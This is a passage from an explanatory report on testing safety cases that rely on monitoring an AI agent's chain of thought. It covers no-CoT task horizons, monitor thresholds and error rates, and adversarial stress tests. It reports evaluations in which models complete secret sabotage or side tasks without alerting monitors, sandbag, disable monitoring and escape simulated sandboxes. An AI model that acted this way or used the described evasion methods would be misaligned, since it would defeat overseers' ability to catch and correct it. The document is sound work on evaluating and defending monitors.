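A test of a very different system supports measuring difficulty in tokens. TypeSafe AI's Jev chooses from a list of options in a single forward pass and writes no text. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) graded 738 real decisions by how many reasoning tokens another model, Qwen3.8-27B, typically needed to get them right. Jev was 99% accurate on decisions that took Qwen fewer than 250 tokens, but 50% accurate on those that took more than 4,000. These token counts aren't comparable with Ward and colleagues' because the two studies used different reference models, and Yang and colleagues took the median length of successful attempts rather than the shortest.

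Their controlled experiments also show what such a scale can miss. The researchers gave Jev a log of a user joining and leaving projects and asked which projects the user belonged to at the end. Jev was always right when the log contained only that user's 16 changes, but accuracy fell to 61% when it also contained other users' changes. Jev still got 99% right when they grouped the user's changes at the end and replaced the other entries with the same amount of essay text, so length wasn't the cause. The answer depended on the same 16 changes each time, but Jev had trouble separating them from similar records.

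A company that uses clean puzzles to measure what a model can do without chain of thought could therefore set its threshold too high or too low for work in a cluttered codebase. A threshold based on how long tasks take people could be wrong in the same way.

### GPT-6 Astra outgrows the suite

Ward and colleagues' forecast for 2030 may have come true within months. In September 2026, Think Fast's developers ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 of its benchmarks, 31 requiring short answers and 6 requiring longer ones. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. It scored 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract pattern puzzles on which GPT-5.5 had scored 1% without a CoT. But Astra solved only 15% of the suite's KenKen puzzles, which involve filling a grid with numbers that satisfy arithmetic rules.

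Benchmarks on which a model gets nearly everything right are of little use for estimating where its ability ends. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the fitted curve was so flat that it put the horizon at 2.5 hours. The resampled estimates had a median of 7.2 hours and a 95% interval from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks in the suite.

The developers therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to 18.7 minutes, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 minutes to 1 hour. When they instead removed benchmarks on which Astra's performance hardly varied, they got 9.2 minutes. Overall, they judged that the horizon is probably around 15 to 40 minutes.

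A critic objected that the data gave no reason to expect zeros. Given Astra's results on the longest real tasks, it could plausibly get about half of new two-to-four-hour tasks right. The critic thought that Astra has no well-defined horizon because its success rate doesn't follow the logistic curve, but that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes.

The developers replied that the unaided curve wasn't informative either, because so many benchmarks were at their ceiling. Astra did badly on some short puzzles, so it would presumably fail longer versions of them, and they found it implausible that a model could do 32 hours' worth of work without a CoT. They also pointed out that the estimate falls even with far fewer additions. Adding three hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks of 32, 64 and 128 hours, would lower the median from 7.2 hours to 1 hour, and adding only the 32-hour one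 would lower it to 1.6 hours. They conceded that the method wasn't especially principled and that the suite needs longer tasks.

The reply is reasonable for a rough forecast, but a company couldn't use the resulting horizon to support its necessity clause. Assuming that Astra scores zero on every added benchmark of two hours or more means assuming much of what the clause claims, which is the same circularity that worried Bob about Alice's proof.

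### The UK institute's measurements

AISI's tests also suggest a large jump. According to a Chinese news report on its December findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra reached about 40 minutes on mathematics without written working, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. The times are estimates of how long strong competition students would need. AISI's earlier estimate for Astra was 30.9 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

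These figures are for one subject, and Astra's silent ability varies widely between subjects. Its horizon was about 24 minutes on the competition mathematics in Think Fast, broadly in line with AISI's results. It was about 15 seconds on KenKen and 2.6 hours on spotting sabotage in a record of an agent's actions. A company that wants a threshold for hidden sabotage in its own code therefore can't take it from a mathematics test or an average over many subjects.

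The human times also depend on who is timed. A strong competition student will solve a problem faster than an average person would. The eight hours in the example are a skilled engineer's time, and nobody has established how to convert between times for these groups.

### Why a 50% horizon is not a safe threshold

Suppose a company reads that Astra's horizon is about 19 minutes and concludes that an eight-hour threshold leaves plenty of room. Eight hours is about 26 times as long. But the horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the example assumption allows only 10%. To find the length at which success falls to some lower rate *s*, we can rearrange the logistic formula:

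$$t = H\left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The fit with the hypothetical benchmarks has a horizon of 18.7 minutes and a slope of 0.554 per unit of the natural logarithm of time. At eight hours, (480/18.7)^0.554 is about 6, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%. Success rates for other lengths follow in the same way:

| Human working time | Predicted success without a CoT |
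|---|---|
| 18.7 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 14% |
| 16 hours | 10% |
| 63 hours | 5% |
| 1,250 hours | 1% |

On these figures, Astra would fail the example's 10% limit with an eight-hour threshold. The company would have to double the threshold to meet that limit, or raise it to about 63 hours to meet a 5% limit.

This calculation extrapolates from a fit that depends on hypothetical data, so the 14% is not a measurement. The curve also doesn't fit its data very well. The developers assumed no success on the added tasks, but the curve predicts 14% at eight hours because one smooth curve has to fit both the short puzzles that Astra fails and the longer tasks that it gets right. Without the added benchmarks, the curve predicts 42% at eight hours and doesn't fall to 10% until about 7,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, which is also hard to believe.

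The result depends heavily on the slope. At the slope of 0.554, success falls to 10% at 53 times the horizon. If the slope were 1, success would fall to 10% at nine times the horizon, or 2.8 hours, and an eight-hour threshold would pass comfortably. A published horizon is therefore not enough to set a threshold, even when it is accurate.

A company can avoid the extrapolation by testing at the threshold. If it draws 29 projects at random from its collection of tasks that take eight hours or more, and the agent completes none of them without a CoT, the company can be 95% confident that the true success rate on that collection is below 10%. This assumes that the agent was trying and that testers had found the best way to prompt it. Such projects cost far more to build than short questions, but 29 of them would give the company better evidence about the clause than thousands of one-minute puzzles.

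### Why silent ability drifts upwards

The length of task that models can do without a CoT will probably keep growing even if no developer tries to increase it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without a CoT to lower perplexity in the base model (the model after its initial training on large amounts of text). Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lowering it is the main aim of that initial training. Reasoning without a CoT therefore seems to improve as a by-product of making models better in general.

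OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a CoT. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what appears in its CoT. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they indicate more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their CoT.

The past trend doesn't show how large the next increase will be. At one doubling every 373 days, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.4 in six months, or 2.1 at the fast end of the 95% interval. But it rose by a factor of about 6 from GPT-5.5 (3 minutes) to Astra (18.7 minutes), which would have taken around 2.7 years at the average rate. AISI's earlier estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra differ by a factor of nearly 9. Both comparisons are rough, but in each the increase is far outside the trend.

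An increase like that can make the example assumption false. Ward and colleagues' post doesn't give the slope for GPT-5.5, but if it were the same as Astra's, GPT-5.5 would complete about 6% of eight-hour tasks without a CoT, which is within the 10% limit. Astra would complete 14%, which is over the limit. A company that tested GPT-5.5, then switched to Astra and kept its old threshold, would be relying on a clause that was no longer true.

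### Margin, expiry and retesting

The safety margin should be based on the tolerated success rate *s* and the pessimistic end of the measurement. For Astra, the upper end of the 95% interval for the horizon is about 1 hour. With the same slope, success would fall to 10% at 53 hours rather than 16. The developers measured the horizon in runs without filler, so a company might multiply by a further 1.3, the typical gain Greenblatt measured from repeating the problem, which would raise the threshold to about 69 hours. This number is only as reliable as the fit, but it gives an idea of how much margin the present uncertainty requires.

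Raising *h* to get a larger margin makes the coverage clause harder to defend. With a threshold of 69 hours, the company has to show that its agent can't cause any of the listed harms through a project that would take an engineer a week. For some harms, there may be no threshold that is both high enough for necessity and low enough for coverage, and the company would have to leave those harms out of the CoT argument.

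No margin of ordinary size would have covered the step to Astra, so a new release should never inherit its predecessor's threshold.

A measurement of a model's silent ability needs an expiry date even if the model doesn't change. Greenblatt's experiments in late 2025 showed that even Claude Opus 3, released in early 2024, could do better when given filler or repeated problems. Anyone who measured this ability at release without trying either would have underestimated it, and might not have found out for well over a year. Six months is a defensible limit, provided that the company also retests whenever someone publishes a better elicitation method.

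Retesting doesn't require repeating every test. Ward and colleagues note that their suite takes little computing power, and suggest that AI companies start tracking the no-CoT horizon. A developer could run the short tests on every new base model, and again after any architecture change or substantial further training. A company that buys access to a model can't always tell when the architecture has changed. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* refers to a proposal that developers disclose how far their architectures allow reasoning outside the text. This disclosure would help such customers know when to retest.

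If the short tests show an increase, the developer should repeat the long projects before relying on the threshold again. It should do the same if the model reaches the ceiling of the short tests, because they can't detect any further increase. The developer should keep saturated benchmarks, because dropping them removes the tasks the model does best and makes its silent ability look smaller. It should also keep adding harder tasks of the same kind until the model fails on real ones.

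## Fixing the monitor and the evasion rate

The legibility clause contains two error rates, the evasion rate *ε* and the false positive rate *φ*, and both depend on how the company runs the monitor. The company therefore has to settle those details before the test. Otherwise, it could respond to every miss by adjusting the monitor.

### What to freeze

For the coding agent in the earlier example, the specification might look like this. The values are again illustrative.

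| Setting | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Monitor model | One saved version of a named model, which the provider can't update during the test |
| Instructions | The exact prompt, including its description of suspicious behaviour |
| What it sees | The unedited CoT, the commands and their results |
| Computing budget | One reading of each run, with at most 20,000 reasoning tokens |
| Flagging threshold | A suspicion score of at least 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
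| Human review | One engineer spends up to ten minutes on each flagged run and may clear it |

The amount of compute a monitor uses is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which summarizes the company's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, compares many monitors reading the work of one model, GPT-5 Thinking. Monitors generally did better when they were larger or reasoned for longer. A company that tests one monitor and then deploys another that uses much less compute has not tested the system it deploys.

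Even a fixed monitor can give the same run different scores, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this is. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) measured this variation by running a selection of monitors three times over the same data at a temperature of 1. The specification should give the temperature and explain how to handle repeated scores that differ.

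"The CoT" also needs defining, because many customers receive only a summary of it. OpenAI's system card reports that even the summaries were often missing when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cyber tasks. A good result from a monitor that read the original CoT wouldn't apply to those customers.

The company must also decide what counts as a flag. OpenAI's internal system gives each detected problem a priority, and only the highest priority pages the security team. In sabotage tests, Astra sometimes avoided a highest-priority flag. Whether those runs count as caught depends on what the company does with lower-priority flags.

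Timing matters for the same reason. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, describes a monitor that runs asynchronously, so the agent doesn't wait for its result. If the agent has already sent the company's model weights to an outside server, a flag can start an investigation but can't prevent the theft. For a harm like this, a run should count as caught only if the flag arrives in time to prevent it.

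Human reviewers add their own errors. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of successful harmful runs, and reviewers wrongly clear 5% of those it flags. The whole system then misses about 6% of successful harmful runs (1 − 0.99 × 0.95). If the company lets reviewers clear flags, it should report this combined rate.

### Comparing monitors with and without the CoT

Even if the example monitor, which reads everything, catches 99% of successful sabotage, the company can't conclude that the agent's CoT is legible, because the monitor may have caught the sabotage from the commands alone. In OpenAI's honeypot test, the monitor that read the full record caught even the successful attacks that contained no CoT, so its perfect score isn't evidence that anyone could have followed Astra's reasoning.

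The test therefore needs the three versions of the monitor that OpenAI used on Astra: one that reads only the CoT, one that reads only the actions and their results, and one that reads both. Wang and colleagues set out the same three versions in their study of looped models. The company should set a separate threshold for each version so that all three have the same false positive rate. Otherwise, a version could appear to catch more only because it flags more of everything.

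If the actions-only monitor misses 30% of successful sabotage and the full monitor misses 1%, the CoT lets the monitor catch nearly all the sabotage it would otherwise miss. If both miss 1%, the CoT adds nothing measurable. The monitoring may still be excellent, but the company should then argue that sabotage is visible in the agent's actions, and it doesn't need the necessity clause.

All three versions of the monitor should be tested on the same runs. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both leaked the same confidential figures, but the actions-only monitor caught Astra more often because, OpenAI found, Astra had hidden them less well. Comparing one monitor on Astra's runs with another on Sol's would have mixed up the value of the CoT with the agents' skill at hiding the leak.

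*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* found that access to the CoT helped when the agent mentioned its secret task there but left no evidence of it in its tool calls. The paper still used actions-only monitors for its main results, since a CoT may be unavailable or unfaithful. A company has a similar reason to publish its actions-only rate, which estimates how much protection would remain if the CoT stopped being informative.

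### OpenAI's monitorability suite

*Monitoring Monitorability* contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which OpenAI divides into three types:

- Intervention: testers change something in the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process: experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that would work, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
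- Outcome-property: testers can check some property of the result, such as whether the code cheats, and the monitor has to predict it.

Outcome-property tests are closest to the legibility clause, because testers can also verify that a sabotage run succeeded. Process tests can show whether a monitor follows the reasoning a task requires. Intervention tests are mostly about why a model acted as it did, like Bürger and colleagues' test of whether a patient's sex influenced a diagnosis.

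OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models it tested in 2025 fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, reading the CoT worked much better than reading only actions and final answers. Monitoring was weak in some places, notably in a test of whether a monitor could tell that a model was trying to please the user.

Models were generally easier to monitor when they wrote longer CoTs, so the specification should also include the agent's reasoning setting. OpenAI reported in 2026 that, at a medium setting, Astra wrote much shorter CoTs than Sol and scored lower in almost every environment. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared CoTs of similar length. A company that tests its agent at a high setting and deploys it at a low one should expect more misses than it measured.

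To study model size, OpenAI pretrained a family of models with amounts of computation that differed by up to about a hundredfold. It then trained them all on the same reinforcement learning tasks and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI suggests that a larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can happen outside the text. It calls the extra computation needed to run the small model for longer a "monitorability tax". The evidence is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

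In a further experiment, models answered a follow-up question, such as whether they had used a hint, and the monitor read the CoT they wrote before replying. This helped, especially when the original CoT was short. Showing the monitor only the reply helped less. A company could use the same technique, but the questions would then be part of the monitor and would need to be frozen too.

### What g-mean² hides

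OpenAI reports most of these results as a single score called g-mean²:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

The true positive rate is the share the monitor flags among runs with the property, and the true negative rate is the share it doesn't flag among runs without the property. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same measure. This measure's main advantage is that a monitor can't score well by flagging everything, because its true negative rate, and therefore its score, would be 0. A monitor that flagged runs by tossing a coin would score 0.25.

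Unfortunately, multiplying the two rates makes it impossible to tell them apart:

| | Quiet monitor | Sensitive monitor |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| True negative rate | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| g-mean² | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| Evasion rate | 10% | 1% |
| False alarms in a million harmless runs | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The two monitors have the same score, but the one that raises fewer alarms misses ten times as many harmful runs. The score can also rise while evasion gets worse. If a monitor's true positive rate falls from 0.99 to 0.90 and its true negative rate rises from 0.80 to 0.95, g-mean² rises from 0.79 to 0.86 while the evasion rate rises from 1% to 10%. When Astra outscored Sol on one coding test, OpenAI traced the difference to false alarms on Sol's runs, so Astra's better score didn't mean that the monitor had caught more cheating.

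Intervention tests have a further complication, because nobody knows which individual answers the hint influenced. OpenAI estimates a minimum, as Bürger and colleagues did for the patient's sex. If the model gives the hinted answer in a share *p*₁ of runs with the hint and *p*₀ without it, the hint must account for at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the hinted answers. With *p*₁ = 60% and *p*₀ = 20%, *R* is two-thirds. The evaluation then divides the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags by *R*, up to a maximum of 1. A monitor that flags half of them gets a true positive rate of 0.75, and one that flags two-thirds gets full marks. But the hint may have influenced more than two-thirds of the answers, so full marks don't rule out misses.

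The true negative rate is doubtful here too. Bürger and colleagues decided not to report one, because an intervention experiment usually can't show that a given answer was free of the influence. So neither *ε* nor *φ* should come from this type of test. A company needs runs where it can check whether the sabotage succeeded.

### The 2026 release and its filtering fix

In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI released most of the suite's datasets and the code for g-mean² in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. They left out evaluations that rely on private or restricted data. They also corrected a statistical mistake in the original method.

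For each problem, they run the model 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. If the intervention has no effect on a problem, the monitor has nothing to detect, so the problem shouldn't count. The original method kept every problem where the target answer was more common with the intervention. But an ineffective intervention will meet that condition about half the time by chance, so the score included many problems where the monitor had "missed" an influence that never existed.

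A stricter rule would keep only problems where the apparent effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. This removes most of the useless problems but exaggerates the effect on those that remain. Suppose the model gives the target answer half the time whether or not the intervention is present. To pass, the problem needs an apparent effect of about 25 percentage points, which about one in 40 such problems will show by chance. Calculating the score from the same runs would count those 25 points as a real effect.

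To solve this, Guan and colleagues randomly assign 60% of the runs to deciding whether a problem qualifies and use the other 40% to calculate its score. With 30 runs of each kind, that means 18 for selection and 12 for scoring. A lucky result in the 18 has no influence on the 12. If fewer than 10% of the problems in an evaluation qualify, they don't report a score for it.

The new filter changed one of the paper's findings. The score on a sandbagging test had appeared to fall during a reinforcement learning run, which could have meant that the model was learning to hide its sandbagging. With the filter, too few problems qualified after about step 600 to report a score. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging in response to the hint, and the apparent decline was noise.

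The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the corrected method, again with 30 responses of each kind, to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size. A company testing the legibility clause should likewise set its threshold on one batch of harmless runs and measure *φ* on another.

### METR's early evaluations

In January 2026, METR published a prototype that is closer to the legibility clause, because its agents have a task to hide. Each agent gets a main task and a secret side task, and has to complete both without alerting a monitor. The monitor is given the main task but not the side task. It reads the record of the run and estimates the probability that the agent was doing something else. METR set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of runs in which the agent had only the main task.

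The six main tasks would take a person from about two minutes to several hours, and the nine side tasks would take from about ten seconds to two hours. The side tasks included counting the odd numbers in a list, installing a software package with a known security flaw and solving a difficult puzzle.

More capable monitors caught more side tasks, and more capable agents completed more of them undetected. When GPT-5 completed its side task, the monitors caught it 52% of the time on average without seeing its reasoning and 80% of the time with it. These are METR's corrected figures from July 2026; the earlier figures, 30% and 88%, made the benefit of reading the CoT look about twice as large. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading the reasoning raised the average only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had only summaries of it, or because the monitors already caught this agent so often without it.

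METR found no convincing relationship between the length of a task and how easy it was to monitor, and thinks this is probably because its set of tasks was small. The result therefore doesn't support the hope that harder sabotage will be easier to catch, but it is only weak evidence against that hope.

The prototype also shows how many harmless runs a company needs. With about 120 harmless runs and a 5% false positive rate, roughly six runs determine the threshold. METR found that this could make its results very uncertain, with intervals around 50 percentage points wide in the worst cases. At the example's rate of 1%, only one of those 120 runs would determine the threshold. With 10,000 harmless runs, about 100 would fall above the threshold, making it much more stable.

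Some records were too long for the monitor to read. This affected 23% of runs for the oldest monitor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and METR gave those runs a suspicion score of zero. A company could instead flag any run that its monitor can't finish reading. This would reduce evasion and raise the false positive rate, so the specification has to include the rule for handling these runs.

### The exact definition

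Let *S*(*r*) be the suspicion score that the monitor gives to a run *r*, and let *τ* be the flagging threshold. The two error rates are

$$\varphi = \Pr[S(r) \ge \tau \mid r \text{ is harmless}],$$

$$\varepsilon = \Pr[S(r) < \tau \mid r \text{ is harmful, succeeds and uses its CoT}].$$

The company chooses *φ*, uses harmless runs to find the monitor threshold that produces it, and then measures *ε* at that threshold. Successful runs without a CoT count as evidence against the necessity clause rather than toward *ε*. The company should publish how many of these runs there were and how many the monitor missed, because otherwise the worst runs could be left out of both tests.

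Using only successful runs in the denominator separates the monitor's performance from the agent's competence. METR's main measure was the share of *all* runs in which the agent completed its side task without triggering a flag, although it also gave results for successful runs alone. If a monitor misses 20% of successful sabotage and an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, 2% of all attempts are both successful and undetected. If a new version of the agent succeeds in 80% of its attempts, that figure rises to 16%, even though the monitor still misses 20% of successful sabotage.

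A company that reported the 2% would make its monitor look ten times better than it is, and would be least prepared when a more capable agent arrived. Counting flagged failures as catches, as in the earlier example of 100 attempts, also overstates the monitor's performance, because an agent that fails at a sabotage project may leave obvious signs of trying.

"Success" needs a test that doesn't depend on the monitor. In its sabotage evaluation, OpenAI used a program to inspect the reconstructed services after each run and check whether, for example, the agent had disabled the monitoring.

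### Choosing *ε* from exposure

An evasion rate that sounds tiny can be too high if the monitor faces enough attempts. Suppose it faces *N* harmful runs that would succeed unless someone stopped them, and misses each one independently with probability *ε*. The probability of at least one miss is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^N.$$

With an evasion rate of 0.1% and 1,000 attempts, the probability that the monitor misses at least one is 63%. At the example's rate of 1%, a miss becomes more likely than not after 69 attempts. To keep the probability of a miss below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the company would need an evasion rate of about 0.005%, or one in 20,000, which is too low to confirm with any realistic number of test runs.

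The attempts may not be independent. Copies of one agent are likely to attempt sabotage in similar ways, so a monitor that misses one copy may miss the next hundred. For the same average evasion rate, this correlation makes at least one miss less likely but many misses more likely.

*N* is hard to estimate because it depends on how often the agent tries to do harm. If it tries once in every 100,000 runs, a million runs contain ten attempts, and an evasion rate of 1% gives about a 10% chance that the monitor misses at least one. But a company can't assume that attempts are this rare just because the agent has behaved well so far. The CoT argument is supposed to hold even if the agent has harmful aims, so it shouldn't depend on the agent seldom acting on them.

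The company has more control over what happens after it catches an attempt. If it shuts down every copy of the agent as soon as it confirms one attempt, the agent can succeed only if the monitor misses the first attempt. The probability of any successful sabotage is then *ε*, however many attempts the agent would have made. In practice, thousands of copies may be running at once, and many could act before anyone confirms the first flag. The number of attempts to plan for is therefore the number that could happen during that delay.

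### Choosing *φ* from review capacity

How quickly people can confirm a flag depends on how many other flags they have to review. At a false positive rate of 1%, a million harmless runs produce 10,000 flags. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 1,670 hours. A company whose agent completed a million runs a day would need more than 200 full-time reviewers. With five reviewers, it could handle 240 flags a day, so its false positive rate could be no higher than 0.024%.

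Reviewers may also stop paying attention if nearly every flag is false. With ten real attempts among 10,000 false alarms, about one flag in a thousand would be real.

OpenAI's simulation of how Astra would behave on 54,218 internal coding tasks illustrates how much the threshold matters. The monitor flagged 13.62% of tasks for low-severity misbehaviour, such as overstating success, and 0.063% for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. At those rates, a million tasks would produce about 136,000 flags of the first kind or about 630 of the second. Many of the flags were probably correct, so these are not false positive rates. A company that measures *φ* on ordinary work therefore needs someone to read the flagged runs and check that they are harmless.

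### Can one rate be enough?

A test needs a number the company commits to in advance. Without one, the company could call any result acceptable, and outsiders couldn't compare one monitor with another or notice when standards slipped. OpenAI writes in the Astra system card that it won't accept further degradation of monitoring beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show its models are aligned. It doesn't give the limit, so nobody outside the company could tell if a later model crossed it.

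The case against a universal number is that the same error does more harm in some settings than in others. If an agent writes code in an isolated workspace, a false alarm may waste only the computing needed to redo the work. At a 20% false positive rate, rerunning each flagged task until it passes takes an average of 1.25 runs per harmless task. That false positive rate is far too high for a system that pages a security team, but 25% more computing could be well worth it if it reduces the evasion rate from 20% to 1%.

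Rerunning has to have a limit, though, because each new run gives a harmful agent another chance. If the agent attempts sabotage every time and the company keeps rerunning the task until the monitor passes it, the sabotage will eventually get through. With a limit of three runs and an evasion rate of 1%, the probability that it gets through is about 3%. The company can then have a person review any task that the monitor has flagged three times. If false alarms were independent, only 0.8% of harmless tasks would need this review, although some will look suspicious every time.

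None of this works if the agent can do irreversible damage before the monitor responds. OpenAI advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions because its monitoring can miss problems. Its *Safety overview* (2026) treats the model's alignment as the main protection against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. A monitor used this way can be useful even with an evasion rate that would be unacceptable if it were the only safeguard. But the additional layer may also weaken without anyone deciding that it should. The commentary *Astra Is Hard To Monitor* considers it very likely that, within a year, monitoring will no longer be able to do what people now use it for.

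The most defensible approach is for the company to set a separate pair of rates, and a response to flags, for each harm on its list. For sabotage in code that hasn't left the workspace, it could accept a *φ* of 20% with at most three runs. For an attempt to copy the model's weights, it could make the agent wait for the monitor's verdict, accept only as many false alarms as its staff can review promptly, and require a much lower *ε*. It shouldn't rely on the legibility clause for any harm where it can't achieve both rates.

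## Running the stress test

A stress test measures how well the monitor performs when the agent is trying to evade it and has help doing so. The company has already chosen its tasks, threshold, monitor and error rates, but careless testing can still make the assumption look stronger than it is. The order of the steps is meant to prevent this by committing the company to its choices before it sees any results.

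### Before the first run

The company writes down the assumption with all its parameters, adds the rule it will use to judge the results, and gives a dated copy to someone outside the team. For the coding agent, the rule might be that testers collect 300 successful sabotage runs in which the agent used its CoT, and that the legibility clause passes only if the monitor flags all 300. A monitor that misses 1% of such runs on average would still pass by luck about 5% of the time.

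If the company could repeat the test in private and publish only the best result, the same monitor's chance of passing at least once would rise from 5% to about 40% over ten tries. The rule should also fix when testing stops, because otherwise the team will be tempted to stop while the results look good.

Next, the company freezes the agent and the monitor. Testers can still develop their approach on practice tasks, but nobody should try it on the real tasks yet. If someone finds a fault partway through the test, such as a monitor that has been receiving only half of each record, the company fixes it, starts again and publishes both sets of results.

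### Checking the test items

The company measured the agent's success without a CoT when it set the difficulty threshold, but it should check this again on the items in the test. The average success rate can be low even if the agent reliably completes some items without a CoT. Suppose the test has 50 sabotage projects, and without a CoT the agent always completes five of them and never completes the rest. Its average is 10%, which is within the example's limit, but the monitor would learn nothing from a clean CoT on those five projects.

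Testers may reasonably leave the five out of the legibility test if they registered a rule for doing so. They must still count the five in the necessity result, because dropping every project the agent can do silently would make the necessity clause true by construction. They should also choose the items on one set of runs and measure on another, as OpenAI's corrected monitorability suite does.

The agent also has to succeed when it can write a CoT. If it fails either way, the project may be too hard for it, and the failure without a CoT doesn't show whether it needs one. Testers also need successful runs to calculate the evasion rate. An agent that completes 40% of its projects needs about 750 attempts to produce 300 successes. If hiding the work lowers its success rate to 10%, it needs about 3,000.

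The stress test takes a lot of computing. Bürger and colleagues used roughly 5,000 hours of AI chip time for their experiments, although they tested only harmless behaviours in models with at most 31 billion parameters. They leave for future work the question of how far dangerous behaviour requires a CoT.

### The adversarial condition

Testers now ask the agent to complete the harmful task without alerting the monitor. They can describe the strength of this adversary by the resources they gave it, which lets other people compare tests without anyone publishing instructions for evasion. One possible scale is:

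| Level | Knowledge of the monitor | Attempts | Outside help | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | One per task | None | None |
| 2 | Full description | One per task | None | None |
| 3 | Full description | Many, up to a stated number | Anything that fits in a prompt | None |
| 4 | Full description | Many, up to a stated number | Anything that fits in a prompt | Up to a stated amount of computing |

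In the experiments Schulz reviews, human-written advice helped models evade the monitor somewhat, and an automated search for strategies helped more.

METR's prototype is near the bottom of the scale. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), which describes the prototype, lists as a limitation that METR didn't try to elicit the agents' best performance at concealment. Only a small minority of runs contained an interesting attempt to hide the side task. METR thinks better prompting could improve its monitors too, so its catch rates come from agents and monitors that had not been fully optimized. It isn't clear which would improve more with further work.

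The level a company needs depends on what it uses the monitor for. Schulz considers a developer that reads CoTs only in pre-release testing, to look for signs of bad intentions. Because this developer controls what the model reads, it can keep material about evasion away from the model or give the monitor the same material, so a level 2 test might be enough.

The developer loses that control in wide deployment, so Schulz would give testers every resource that fits in a prompt. This corresponds to level 3, and he argues that the safety case fails if any prompt lets the model evade the monitor. The coding agent in the example belongs at this level even if only the company's own engineers use it, because it reads public code and documentation.

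Schulz leaves open how much training to allow at level 4, since the comparison with the pressure on the model during development is hard to make. A developer that never trains a model against a monitor may still push it towards less revealing CoTs in other ways:

- Rewarding short CoTs can encourage compressed language that people can't follow.
- Penalizing a topic in the model's answers can make the model mention it less in its CoT as well.
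- Fixing only the problems that a monitor finds favours the problems it misses.

Nobody knows how much training a model specifically to evade a monitor is equivalent to these diffuse pressures, so the limit in the example, 1% of the compute used for the agent's reinforcement learning, is a guess. A company could make its result more useful by reporting the evasion rate at several limits, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. Readers could then see how much training it takes before the monitor begins to fail, and revise their judgement if someone later finds a better way to compare the two kinds of pressure.

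The testers' skill matters as well as their resources. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (AISI, 2026) found that the same monitor's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how well the testers had prepared.

Passing the stress test applies only to the amount of effort the testers put in. A company can report that its monitor missed no successful sabotage at level 3, with 200 attempts per task and two months' work by four experienced testers, but it can't conclude from this that the agent is unable to evade the monitor.

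A large budget also doesn't guarantee that the test resembles real misconduct. Before deployment there are no real cases to copy, so testers have to invent them. According to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), showing that invented cases are representative is an unsolved problem.

### Scoring the runs

A program can often check whether the agent completed its task without using the monitor's verdict. But an engineer may have to judge whether some kinds of sabotage succeeded, such as adding a subtle flaw to code. The engineer shouldn't know which runs the monitor flagged, because they could easily decide that an unflagged run hadn't really succeeded.

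Refusals should be counted separately, because when an agent declines to attempt sabotage, testers learn nothing about its ability or the monitor. According to 凤凰网, AISI tried to get Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only its actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts it made succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so only about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape.

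Both percentages are correct, but 45% is the better guide to what would happen if a later version stopped refusing. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the model still refused most of the time. To get enough attempts to study, a company may have to spend part of its elicitation budget on reducing refusals.

The company should also plant some cases that any working monitor ought to catch, such as runs in which the CoT openly describes the sabotage. If the monitor misses these, something is probably wrong with the test, and a low flag rate elsewhere can't be trusted. It also helps to keep the monitor's explanations, because a monitor that never noticed the behaviour needs a different fix from one that noticed it but didn't flag it. METR found that its monitors fairly often described the odd behaviour accurately but didn't consider it suspicious enough to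 flag.

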